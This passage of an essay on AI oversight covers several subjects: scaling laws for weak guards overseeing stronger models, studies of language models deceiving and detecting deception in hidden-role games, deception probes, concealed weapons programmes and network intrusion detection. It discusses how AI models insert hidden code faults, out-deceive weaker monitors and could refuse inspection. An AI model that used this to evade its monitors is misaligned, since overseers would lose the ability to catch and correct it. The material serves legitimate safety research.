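| 400 points higher | 91% |
| 800 points higher | 99% |
| 1,200 points higher | 99.9% |

Engels and colleagues point out that if a guard has to win every contest, its chance of keeping control falls exponentially with the number of contests. A guard that wins 99% of independent contests has only an even chance of surviving 69 of them. It would need a lead of about 2,000 Elo points to have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000.

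### How general ability affects each role

Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They admit that this measure is imperfect, since votes may partly reflect what people like rather than ability. They then plotted each model's skill in each role against its rating.

They expected skill to stay flat until a model could play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once no better play was possible. A simple counting game confirmed this. Two players take turns counting upwards by one to four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11 and 16. Once a model has found this strategy, more intelligence cannot improve its play.

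The relationship between general ability and skill differed across the oversight games. In Mafia, both roles improved with general ability, but guards improved faster. In Wargames, guards improved while their opponents barely improved. The same was true of Debate on three of its four question sets, where more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge. On the fourth set, neither role improved much.

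In the code game, opponents' performance rose steeply with their general capability, while guards' performance stayed nearly flat. Guards started with a large advantage, however, and even the strongest opponents won only about half their games against the weakest guards. More capable opponents produced working faults more often but weren't better at hiding them. Guards caught about the same share of working faults whichever opponent had written them.

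If rivals were like this, a guardian would face a larger number of workable projects as rivals improved, but each project would be no harder to recognise. The code game is weak evidence for that, because many of the faults would have been obvious to a person, and real attacks can involve many files. The game also seems not to penalise false alarms, so a guard that flagged every program would never lose.

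### Chains of overseers

Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how well a weak guard could oversee an opponent 400 points higher in general ability:

| Game | Guards' line | Opponents' line | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Nearly flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Code game | Nearly flat | Steep | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Nearly flat | 9.4% |

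These figures are for chains of overseers. A trusted model first oversees a slightly stronger one. If oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

For example, suppose that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role, and that guards have a 400-point advantage over opponents of equal general ability. A guard has an even chance of beating an opponent whose general ability is 400 points higher. With one intermediate model halfway between them, the guard at each step has a 200-point advantage and wins 76% of the time. The chance of winning both steps is 58%, so the chain does better than the single guard.

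Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best result, and one step was an option, so a single guard starting from the same place would do no better than the percentages in the table. In Debate, a judge who guessed would be right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. A shorter online version of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* adds that success falls quickly to zero beyond a general gap of about 1,000 points.

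However, these estimates extend the lines beyond the data. The weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had a general rating of 1103 and the strongest, ChatGPT-4o, had 1377, a gap of only 274 points. All 14 models date from early 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with models from 2026.

A chain could help designers who want to build a more capable guardian one step at a time. It is less useful for policing, because an outside rival does not become a trusted overseer after the guardian stops it. A guardian that its designers keep weak at planning has to win each contest by itself.

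### Where a detection specialist would fit

A guardian specialised in detection would have low general ability but a high guard rating, so it would appear far above the guards' line on these graphs. The formula for winning does not include general ability, so it predicts the same results for this specialist as for a much more capable generalist with the same guard rating. Engels and colleagues suggest that a judge specialised in oversight might remain effective against extremely persuasive debaters, but they tested no specialists.

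The formula gives the size of the lead a specialist needs. In Wargames, a 9.4% success rate means the first guard in the chain is at least 390 points behind its final opponent. To win 99% of the time, it would need about 1,200 more points of guard skill than a model of its general ability normally has. If the opponents' line really is flat, that would be enough no matter how capable rivals became.

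If opponents' skill at the contest rises with their general ability, a specialist's lead will shrink. Suppose a guardian starts 800 skill points ahead and rivals gain half a point of skill for every point of general ability. After rivals have gained 800 general points, the guardian's lead is 400 and it wins 91% of contests instead of 99%. After they have gained 1,600, it wins half. Its designers would have to keep improving its detection, unless greater general ability eventually stopped helping rivals.

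Detection alone may not produce a high guard rating in every game. In Debate and the code game, the guard only has to judge the material it is given. Villagers in Mafia also have to persuade one another. The monitor in Wargames has to choose its actions every month, so a poor planner could notice everything and still respond badly.

The formula also assumes that a single number can measure how hard a guard is to beat. Ordinary ratings would have made KataGo an overwhelming favourite against the adversary that beat it, and a specialist's rating could be just as misleading.

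### Comparing deception and detection

Whether designers could build such a specialist depends partly on whether detection can improve without planning. Hidden-role games give some indirect evidence, because deceiving others throughout a game requires planning. Several research groups have compared how well the same models deceive and how well they detect deception.

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used a game in which two impostors try to eliminate five crewmates without getting caught. They ran 2,054 games with 18 models. Models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were much better impostors than the others, but not much better crewmates. In 400 games between two other models, Llama 3.3 was the better impostor and the much smaller Phi-4 was the better crewmate.

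Greater capability helped deceivers more than detectors, which seems bad for overseers. But the detection rating counts all crewmate wins, including those achieved by completing assigned tasks, so a model could earn a good rating without identifying anyone.

*WOLF* (2025) lists earlier games with a similar imbalance, including one in which GPT-4 lied convincingly but was poor at spotting lies. In the paper's own 100 games of Werewolf, models judged one another's statements one at a time. They were right about 52% of the time overall, and 71–73% of the time when they called a statement deceptive. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also describes models as better at deceiving than at detecting deception, but bases this on earlier studies.

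*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) found that the models that were better at accusing saboteurs were generally also better at sabotage. The study covered more than 1,000 games with 12 models. In each mission of the game, five players secretly choose whether to cooperate or sabotage the group. The researchers scored accusations directly and gave more credit for finding a saboteur when there were few.

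Individual models did not always fit that pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most successful saboteur. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate accuser but finished eleventh of 12 models overall. Gemini is a general-purpose model, so its results do not show how far designers could separate the two abilities by training for detection alone.

More reasoning does not necessarily help a deceiver. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, a thesis about the game Secret Hitler, found a gap between models' conversational ability and their strategic depth. Asking models to reason step by step or giving them a memory did not improve their performance, and with these aids the hidden minority's win rates were up to 23.2% worse. Conversing convincingly and planning a deception may therefore be partly separate skills too.

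### A good detector against a stronger deceiver

The forum post *carrot parsnip a social deduction game for llm evals* describes a small experiment that comes closer to testing a specialist. Four ordinary players try to identify one hidden player. The group talks for three rounds and then votes to eliminate someone. Eliminating a player at random would find the hidden player in one game out of five.

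In a tournament among five inexpensive models, Grok 4.1 Fast was much better than the others at finding the hidden player, but not significantly better at hiding. Most of its opponents were different models, so it might have been voting out whoever wrote differently from itself. To check this, the experimenter ran 100 games with four copies of Grok and one Claude Haiku 3. Haiku was the hidden player in half the games, and everyone was innocent in the other half. The Grok copies voted Haiku out in 23 of the 50 games in which Haiku was hiding and 5 of the 50 in which it was innocent.

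This gives a detection probability of 46% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, so an accusation multiplies the odds of guilt by 4.6. That is useful when one player in five is guilty, but not when violations are as rare as a guardian would expect.

The experimenter then gave the role of hidden player to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more capable model. Sonnet beat Grok in all ten games, then in another ten under slightly different rules. Random eliminations would have caught Sonnet about four times in those 20 games, so Grok did worse than chance. In nine games among copies of Sonnet, the hidden player won five, lost three and drew one. The experimenter concluded that a detector must be at least close in intelligence to the deceiver.

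That conclusion is plausible for games decided entirely by conversation, but the evidence is thin. The test included only twenty games, and Grok had no special training in detection. It also had no records to check and could judge the hidden player only by what that player chose to say. Still, the test shows that success against ordinary deceivers can be a poor guide to success against a stronger one.

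Newer models have since played similar games. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led a public Werewolf ranking in January 2026. The ranking combined each model's results from both sides of the game, so it does not show whether the models had improved more as deceivers or as detectors.

### Human lie detection

People are also poor at judging honesty from what someone says. *In their own words* describes a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo of 206 studies with 24,483 judges. The judges had to decide on the spot, without training or aids, whether each speaker was lying, and they were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, partly because people tend to assume that others are honest.

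These judges had a detection probability of 47% and a false-alarm rate of 39%, so an accusation from one of them raises the odds of a lie by a factor of only 1.2. The 54% is not directly comparable with the 52% from Werewolf, because the tasks differ. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) warns that even when people and models play the same kind of game, differences in the timing of their conversations make the results hard to compare.

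Experience does not seem to help people detect lies. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* reports that police officers, judges and psychiatrists did no better than novices; both groups averaged between 53% and 55%. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* found an average accuracy of 55.7%. The people judging showed no consistent differences in skill, but some speakers were consistently easier to catch than others. If this is right, accuracy depends more on the liar than on the person judging, and designers may have few human specialists to imitate.

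One possible reason is that behaviour reveals little about honesty. *Deceptively simple* describes a review of 158 possible signs of lying, such as vocal pitch and the length of a response. Several were related to deception, but so loosely that they were almost useless for detecting it. A person's behaviour varies a great deal even when they are telling the truth. A guardian might still detect some deception by combining many weak signs.

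A guardian would do better to check statements against records. The director of a supposed weather-forecasting centre may lie convincingly, but the centre's purchases and electricity use can still expose the lie if they don't match those of a forecasting centre. The human experiments mostly exclude such checks, so they provide a baseline for judging statements alone but are a poor guide to what an investigator with independent evidence can find.

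An overseer may also be able to inspect an AI system's internal activity. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, on the internal activity of the Phi-4 model. They tested it on the game *Among Us*, using only examples from outside the game for training. The probe, which did no planning and had no model of the deceiver's intentions, scored a random deceptive action above a random honest one about 99% of the time.

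Almost all the deception came from impostors, so Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's probe may partly have been detecting the model's assigned role rather than deception itself. *Telling FIBS* (2026) provides data for separating the two. It sorts statements from Werewolf games by whether the speaker had a deceptive role and whether the statement contained a falsehood, with 1,673 examples of each combination. A guardian could use such a probe only on systems whose internal activity it could read, and a rival with something to hide would have a strong reason to refuse access.

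## Case histories of hidden weapons programmes

Governments with secret weapons programmes also refuse access, and other states have spent decades trying to find out what those governments were hiding. The overseers in these cases were people, who both detect and plan, but the records often show what evidence they had and whether they missed something or saw it without understanding it.

### The Soviet Biopreparat network

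In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of biological weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the country was then beginning to massively expand a weapons programme that dated from the 1920s. The army already ran its own laboratories. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* describes a second, top-secret system that the government created in the 1970s under civilian cover. This system, Biopreparat, eventually had tens of thousands of staff.

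The convention does not provide for inspections, so foreign governments had to rely on satellite images, published research and the accounts of emigrants. To them, Biopreparat looked like a civilian organisation, and it did make vaccines and other medical products.

An anthrax outbreak gave outsiders a large clue about the army's side of the Soviet programme. In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 64 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory there, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Matthew Meselson of Harvard University and his colleagues found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Finding this pattern required the victims' addresses and workplaces, which outsiders could not obtain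 in 1979, but no insight into Soviet strategy.

Biopreparat concealed its weapons work for about 15 years. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its four main research institutes, defected to Britain. *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001) credits him with first alerting Western intelligence to the extent of the work. The Federation of American Scientists says he revealed an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992 and supplied more detail. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the programme had existed.

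Even then, outsiders learned about only part of the Soviet programme, because its secrecy rules limited what defectors knew. Zilinskas points out that the defectors and other witnesses described the ostensibly civilian side, while the Ministry of Defence ran the larger and more important part in strict secrecy. According to the National Defense University, even Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared to know how the leadership made its main decisions.

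### Iraq under inspection

Before the Gulf War of 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found it in order. Iraq described its nuclear work as peaceful, but it was working on a bomb in buildings that the inspectors did not visit. By January 1991 it was within a few years of producing one. A survey commissioned by the US Air Force found that the air campaign's target list contained two nuclear sites at the start of the war. Inspectors later uncovered more than twenty.

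The ceasefire terms gave inspectors much wider powers. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear search, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), covered chemical weapons, biological weapons and long-range missiles. In its first declaration, in April 1991, Iraq admitted to some of its missiles and chemical weapons but completely concealed its nuclear and biological weapons programmes.

Iraq had by then kept its nuclear programme secret for about ten years, but the secret lasted only a few more months. A defector described equipment for enriching uranium, and inspectors photographed trucks carrying some of it away. In September, inspectors in Baghdad found papers on weapons work. When they refused to give the papers back, Iraqi guards held them in a car park for four days. Western analysts had missed the programme earlier partly because Iraq had revived an enrichment method that the United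 States had given up in the 1940s, and they had not expected anyone to use it.

The biological programme survived four years of inspections. Its main factory, Al Hakam, supposedly made animal feed and pesticide. UNSCOM suspected the site but could not prove what it was for, so it turned to the suppliers' records and found that Iraq had imported roughly 40 tonnes of the nutrients that laboratories use to grow bacteria. Iraqi hospitals needed perhaps 200 kg a year, and Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes. On 1 July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents in bulk but denied putting them into weapons.

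In August 1995 Husayn Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government expected him to talk, so it withdrew its latest "full, final and complete" declaration and led UN inspectors to his chicken farm. The farm held boxes of documents about the weapons programmes, which officials claimed he had hidden there. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on top of the boxes, as if someone had thrown dirt over them to make them look old. Iraq then admitted to having filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents.

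Iraq made its first major admission about its biological programme when it could no longer explain the import figures. This was five weeks before the defection of Husayn Kamil, which people often credit with exposing the programme. His defection mattered because Iraqi leaders did not know what he would say, and they disclosed far more than the inspectors had been able to prove.

Iraq also tried to learn where inspectors would go next. In 1991 UNSCOM often gave a day's notice of its visits, and Iraqi intelligence officers later spied on the inspectors. In Dresher's inspection game, the inspector's guarantee depends on keeping each random choice secret, which UNSCOM often failed to do.

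Iraq's admissions in 1995 did not restore trust. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq's highest leaders had organised the deception, and began searching for documents at sites linked to them. In July 1998 a team at air force headquarters found a paper about how many chemical munitions Iraq had used in its war with Iran, but Iraqi officials seized it from the chief inspector's hands. American laboratories had found traces of a nerve agent on fragments of missile warheads, although French and Swiss laboratories reached no firm conclusion. Iraqi leaders decided that cooperating led only to more scrutiny and longer sanctions. An overseer that wants confessions has to make confessing better for the other side than continuing to hide.

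### India's nuclear tests

India's nuclear tests of May 1998 broke no treaty that India had signed, but the United States badly wanted to prevent them. American satellites regularly photographed the desert test site at Pokhran. In 1995 the images had revealed preparations for a test, and American diplomats had used them to persuade India to stop.

India also learned from the protest what the satellites could see, and Clark (2021) writes that Indian planners used this knowledge to prepare an elaborate deception. As political cover, officials told American visitors that the new government would review its nuclear policy before deciding anything. The secret had to last only a few weeks. India set off explosions on 11 and 13 May and announced them itself. Seismometers abroad clearly recorded the first set, but seismologists found no clear trace of the second.

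The deception was incomplete. According to the National Security Archive, a research library in Washington, satellite images could have given early warning, but nobody analysed them in time. No image analyst responsible for India was on alert the night the first clear signs appeared. The satellites collected many more images than people examined straight away.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* spreads the blame for failing to foresee the tests among intelligence analysts and policy officials throughout the government. India's governing party had said in its election manifesto that it would exercise the option to acquire nuclear weapons. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official inquiry, told reporters that American officials had assumed the party would act as they would have in its place, treating the promise as campaign talk and avoiding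 the sanctions that a test would bring. Jeffrey Richelson, a historian of intelligence quoted by DNA India, attributed the failure partly to Indian secrecy but also blamed Washington for paying too little attention.

A detection-specialised guardian would have examined every image, so it might have raised the alarm in time without understanding Indian politics. It could also have made the mistake of 1995 by showing India the images behind the accusation. A suspect who sees the evidence can learn which signs to remove next time, so whether to reveal it is a strategic decision. Designers could reduce the risk with a fixed rule against showing suspects such images, though this would make it harder to convince anyone else.

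### Syria's reactor

Syria had agreed to IAEA inspections, but the inspectors visited only the sites it declared, and it had not declared a square building in the desert near the Euphrates. American intelligence officials said in April 2008 that construction had begun in about 2001 with North Korean help. They had noticed the building in satellite images before they knew what it was for. From above, it had none of the usual features of a reactor.

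Photographs from inside the building settled the question in 2007 by showing a reactor under construction that resembled one in North Korea. Israel bombed the site that September, about six years after work began. Syria said the building had been an ordinary military one, cleared away the remains and replaced it with a new structure. The IAEA visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium that did not match anything Syria had declared. Syria attributed the particles to Israeli bombs. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

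American analysts could see the building for some time without knowing what it was for. More images of the roof would have helped little. They might have guessed its purpose earlier by combining its location with what they knew about Syrian contacts with North Korean nuclear officials, but the same guess would have fitted many other unexplained buildings.

The officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had not found the other facilities such a programme would need. American analysts had made this distinction less carefully when they assessed Iraq five years earlier.

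### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, partly because of this judgement. The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and questioned captured officials until September 2004. Its findings, which include *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), are known as the Duelfer report after Charles Duelfer, who headed the group in its final months.

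The group concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons the same year. Iraq continued its biological programme for longer but abandoned it by 1996. Saddam wanted to rebuild some of these weapons once sanctions ended, though he had no written plan to do so. His most urgent aim was to have sanctions lifted, and any new programme would have put that at risk.

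Iraq could not easily prove that the weapons were gone, because it had secretly destroyed many of them in the summer of 1991 to hide how many there had been, and had kept poor records. Inspectors could not account for all the weapons, much as nuclear accountants sometimes cannot account for plutonium that nobody stole.

Saddam also had a reason to leave some doubt. He regarded Iran as Iraq's main enemy and feared that inspections would expose how weak Iraq had become. RFE/RL's report on Duelfer's testimony to the US Senate describes a strategy of deliberate ambiguity meant mainly to deter Iran. Saddam therefore needed the UN to believe that he had no weapons while Iran suspected that he did, even though each could hear what he told the other.

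The evidence that Saddam was deliberately bluffing is weaker than the evidence that the weapons were gone. Much of the evidence for a bluff comes from captured officials who faced possible prosecution, and the Duelfer report warns that many detainees shifted blame to people who could not contradict them. One of Saddam's closest associates said that Saddam never discussed deception as a policy. Pride and old habits of secrecy may explain some of the ambiguity.

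Outsiders interpreted Iraq's conduct as concealment, whatever its motive. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, played the UN an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi officer told another to remove references to nerve agents. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* describes a later study of Iraqi records, which found that Powell had misinterpreted the order and that Iraqi forces were removing traces of old programmes to comply with UN demands. The Iraq Survey Group also revisited 11 ammunition depots where analysts had seen suspicious activity before the war. It found plausible innocent explanations, including for the depot that analysts had considered the strongest case.

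The CIA completed a review of these mistakes in 2006, and it became public in 2012. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the agency blamed its analysts for failing to view Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism", as the actions of a paranoid dictatorship. In Time's summary, analysts believed Saddam was still lying about having such weapons because he had lied about it before.

That inference had some basis, since Iraq had lied for years and its last declaration before the war was again incomplete. But the analysts' theory could explain any result. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that Iraq has hidden weapons and thinks a thorough search would find them 70% of the time. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' theorem lowers that confidence to 73%, and a second independent search that finds nothing lowers it to 45%. But if the analyst assumes that Iraq hides weapons so well that each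 search has only a 10% chance of finding them, two empty searches still leave the analyst 88% sure.

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections before the war. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and began destroying them, but found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. An overseer that relied only on what it had detected would have been closer to the truth than the analysts who reasoned about Saddam's intentions.

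Better strategic reasoning could also have helped. PBS (2004) reports that Duelfer, who had expected to find more weapons, saw Iraq's decision to admit the inspectors as a key sign that it had no large stockpiles. But even spies close to the leadership might have been wrong, since RFE/RL reports that many senior Iraqi officers did not know until late 2002 whether their country had such weapons. A skilled strategist would have had good reason to become less certain that Iraq had weapons, but little reason to be confident that it had none.

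The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* says Saddam also misjudged American intentions, partly because he believed the CIA was much better at spying than it was. A rival could also misjudge a guardian's ability, and if it overestimates that ability, it may not see any need to prove its innocence.

### What exposed the programmes

The five real programmes compare as follows:

| Programme | What overseers could see | Cover story | How long it held | What exposed it |
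|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | Institutes from outside and from space | Civilian medicine | About 15 years | A defector |
| Iraq, nuclear | Declared material only, until 1991 | Peaceful research | About 10 years | A defector, inspections and documents |
| Iraq, biological | Most sites, from 1991 | Animal feed and pesticide | About 10 years, including four of inspections | Import records, then a defection that brought out documents |
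| India, 1998 tests | The test site from space | A policy review | A few weeks | India's own announcement |
| Syria, reactor | The building from space | Ordinary military use | About 6 years | Photographs from inside |

Defectors helped expose three of the five programmes, as did documents or photographs from inside them. Sampling found uranium in Syria only after the building was gone, and gave disputed results on Iraq's warheads. Satellite images alone did not expose any of the programmes, although they showed the Syrian building and contained a warning about India.

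Better access would have helped most with Biopreparat. Outsiders needed to get inside the Soviet institutes to find the weapons work there, but they did not need a deeper theory of Soviet intentions. Inspectors uncovered the Iraqi biological programme by checking records, which a detection-specialised guardian should do very well. In India's case, closer attention to existing images might have been enough.

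Strategic understanding mattered more for Iraq's nuclear programme and Syria's reactor. Someone asking how Iraq could get enriched uranium unnoticed might have thought of an abandoned enrichment method. A guardian's designers could include such old and unlikely routes in the list they prepare in advance. Identifying the Syrian reactor required connecting a building of unknown purpose with a foreign partner, partly by linking records and partly by guessing what the two governments might want from each other.

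However, getting the evidence often took planning. UNSCOM's staff decided which suppliers to ask, when to arrive without warning and which offices were likely to hold revealing papers. Intelligence agencies had to persuade defectors that they would be safe. A guardian that had excellent sensors but could not do these things would depend on people to do them.

### The programmes nobody found

Historians can study only the programmes that were revealed, so the average time these stayed hidden underestimates the average for all programmes. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before its president told parliament about them in 1993. Foreign agencies had long suspected that the programme existed, but historians might know much less about it if South Africa had kept quiet. The military part of the Soviet biological programme remains poorly understood because officials have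 disclosed little about it.

The sample also favours exposure by defectors, because a programme with tens of thousands of staff has many people who might leave. If Biopreparat averaged 15,000 staff over its 15 hidden years, its first important defector appeared after about 225,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a project with 500 people would have about a 1% chance of producing one in five years. A single case cannot establish the rate, and most countries were far easier to leave than the Soviet Union. Still, the success of defectors against very large programmes is weak evidence of how well they would expose small ones.

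Political upheaval also helped expose several of the programmes. Iraq had to admit inspectors after losing a war, and much of the testimony about Biopreparat appeared only after the Soviet state collapsed. An overseer cannot count on such upheaval while a violation is still under way.

False accusations are hard to count too. Investigators could confirm that Iraq had no stockpiles in 2003 because the occupation let them search the country and question its leaders for more than a year. Suspicions about other countries rarely get such a thorough test, so some mistaken ones are probably still recorded as unproven programmes. A guardian trained on this history would therefore have too few examples of successful concealment and of false alarms.

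## Field records of intrusions into monitored computer networks

Network defenders have far more past cases to learn from than weapons inspectors, who have only a few exposed programmes. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, spent over 500,000 hours investigating intrusions in 2025. The defenders' work is also closer to a guardian's. Their software records huge numbers of events, nearly all of them innocent, and is meant to pick out the few hostile ones, while intruders study the software and adapt to it.

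### Signatures and anomalies

Signature detection compares each event with a list of traces from earlier attacks, such as the digital fingerprint of a malicious file or the address of a server that attackers have used. It seldom flags innocent users, and an analyst who gets an alarm knows what it means. But somebody has to discover an attack before its signature can go on the list. Anomaly detection learns what is normal for a network and raises an alarm when something deviates. It can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it also flags many harmless events.

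Intruders evade signatures by changing their tools and addresses. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) warns that they now do this so quickly that lists of known traces are no longer enough by themselves. Intruders evade anomaly detection by behaving like legitimate users. If an intruder uses an accountant's stolen password during office hours to open the accountant's usual files, very little looks odd. The detector may also learn to treat an intruder as normal if the intruder was already there when it began learning, just as a plutonium plant's accounts may not reveal a steady theft that began when the plant opened.

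Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why anomaly detection filled research papers but was rare in working networks, where signatures dominated. Machine learning was already succeeding at spam filtering and product recommendations. They argued that those tasks are easier in several ways:

- A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector has to recognise attacks after seeing only normal traffic, and machine learning is much better at finding things that resemble its examples than things that don't.
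- A bad book recommendation costs a shop almost nothing. Each false alarm costs an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage.
- Traffic varies enormously even within one network, so innocent activity often looks strange.
- An alarm that says only "this is unusual" leaves the analyst to work out what happened and whether it matters. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap.
- Companies rarely share their traffic, so researchers were still testing detectors on artificial data about ten years old.

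"Outside the Closed World," a 2010 paper on using machine learning to detect network intrusions, advises designers to aim each detector at one narrow kind of attack. It describes skilled evasion of anomaly detectors as a small risk in many networks, because most attackers look for any weak target and do not bother to study a particular detector. This reasoning does not apply to a guardian AI, because its most dangerous rivals would have good reason to study it.

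Some of these difficulties have eased since 2010. Sensors on individual computers now record much more than network traffic, and Kutscher recommends detectors that flag departures from normal behaviour. Language models can also narrow the semantic gap by reading and explaining alarms. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, uses a language model to sort its security alarms. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how this system uncovered a break-in in July 2026 by connecting several alarms. The company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually have taken people days.

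This is one success, and Hugging Face does not report how many false alarms its system raises in an ordinary week. That number matters a great deal because real attacks are so rare.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry into a network and its discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives these figures for the cases it investigated in 2025:

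| Intrusions | Dwell time |
|---|---|
| All | 14 days (median) |
| Espionage | 122 days (median) |
| North Korean IT workers | 122 days (median) |
| Those using BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program that keeps a way in open | 393 days (average) |

Briefly's *M-Trends 2026* gives an overall median of 146 days for 2015. Earlier editions of Mandiant's data show it falling to 56 days in 2019 and a low of 10 in 2023, before it rose to 11 and then 14.

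The fall does not mean that defenders have become ten times better at finding spies. A median is insensitive to the slowest cases: if nine intrusions take five days to find and one takes 400, the median is five days. Many intruders also reveal themselves. In a ransomware attack, criminals typically lock the victim's files and demand payment, so sooner or later they have to say that they are there. Mandiant recorded how victims first learned of an intrusion:

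| Who told the victim | All cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or systems | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

More ransomware therefore shortens the median dwell time even if detection doesn't improve. More espionage may explain the recent rise. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8%, so the median could have risen even if defenders found each kind of intruder as quickly as before. Victims do seem to have become better at detecting intrusions themselves, since their share of detections was only 43% in 2024.

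These cases also come from a single vendor, Mandiant, which sells security services. Its figures cover only the incidents it investigated, and no investigator can count undiscovered intrusions.

The longest cases in Mandiant's data seem to be mainly failures of detection. Intruders stayed on equipment such as routers, which often cannot run the usual sensors. Many organisations also delete their logs after 90 days. At least half of the espionage cases lasted longer than that, so the records of how they began may have been deleted before anyone looked. A guardian could avoid losing these records by keeping its logs for decades.

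Criminal groups increasingly specialise, with one getting into a network and another doing the damage, much as a guardian's rivals might divide a project among several participants. The median time between the two steps fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group's work often looks like a minor infection, so defenders who rank alarms by apparent seriousness may leave it until too late. Mandiant advises them to treat minor alarms as signs of something worse and to look at events together. A guardian could follow both of these fixed rules without working out who the partners are, but it would have to investigate many more harmless alarms.

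### The SolarWinds compromise

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), intruders entered the company's systems as early as January 2019. The American government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. In spring 2020 SolarWinds unknowingly began sending its customers updates that contained the intruders' hidden code, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The White House said in February 2021 that the intruders had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

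FireEye, a security company that owned Mandiant at the time, was one of the intruders' victims and exposed them. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that a member of the security staff noticed a colleague had two phones registered for confirming logins, and called to ask about it. The colleague had not registered the second one. Investigators traced the intruders to FireEye's Orion server, took the program apart and found the hidden code. FireEye published its findings on 13 December 2020, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect Orion the same day.

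The unfamiliar phone was a small anomaly, and a telephone call was enough to show that it mattered, without any theory of Russian strategy. The government's network sensors, known as Einstein, relied on signatures and had none for this attack. Once FireEye published some, defenders everywhere could search their existing records for matches.

Others had seen signs months earlier. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2023 that the Justice Department had noticed unusual traffic from a server running a trial copy of Orion in late May 2020. The department brought in Mandiant and asked SolarWinds for help, but SolarWinds' engineers found no flaw in their code, and the inquiry faded out in July. That month the security company Volexity was removing the same intruders from an American think tank. Volexity also suspected the Orion server but could not prove it.

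Mandiant took part in both the inquiry that failed and the one that succeeded, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain the failure. Each early investigator had one suspicious server and could reasonably think that somebody had broken into that machine. Two suspicious Orion servers in unrelated organisations would have pointed to Orion itself. A guardian with both sets of records could have made the connection by comparing them, which is detection work.

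### Volt Typhoon

On 24 May 2023, Microsoft and the security agencies of the United States and four allies disclosed that a Chinese state group had broken into American critical infrastructure networks, including some in Guam, a Pacific island with important US military bases. Microsoft called the group Volt Typhoon and said it had been active since mid-2021. Tom Burt, a Microsoft executive, told the *New York Times* that analysts had found the group while investigating an intrusion at an American port, then traced it to other networks.

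In February 2024, CISA and its partners published *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. They had confirmed intrusions by a Chinese state-sponsored group at communications, energy, transport and water organisations. In some of them, the group had kept its access for at least five years.

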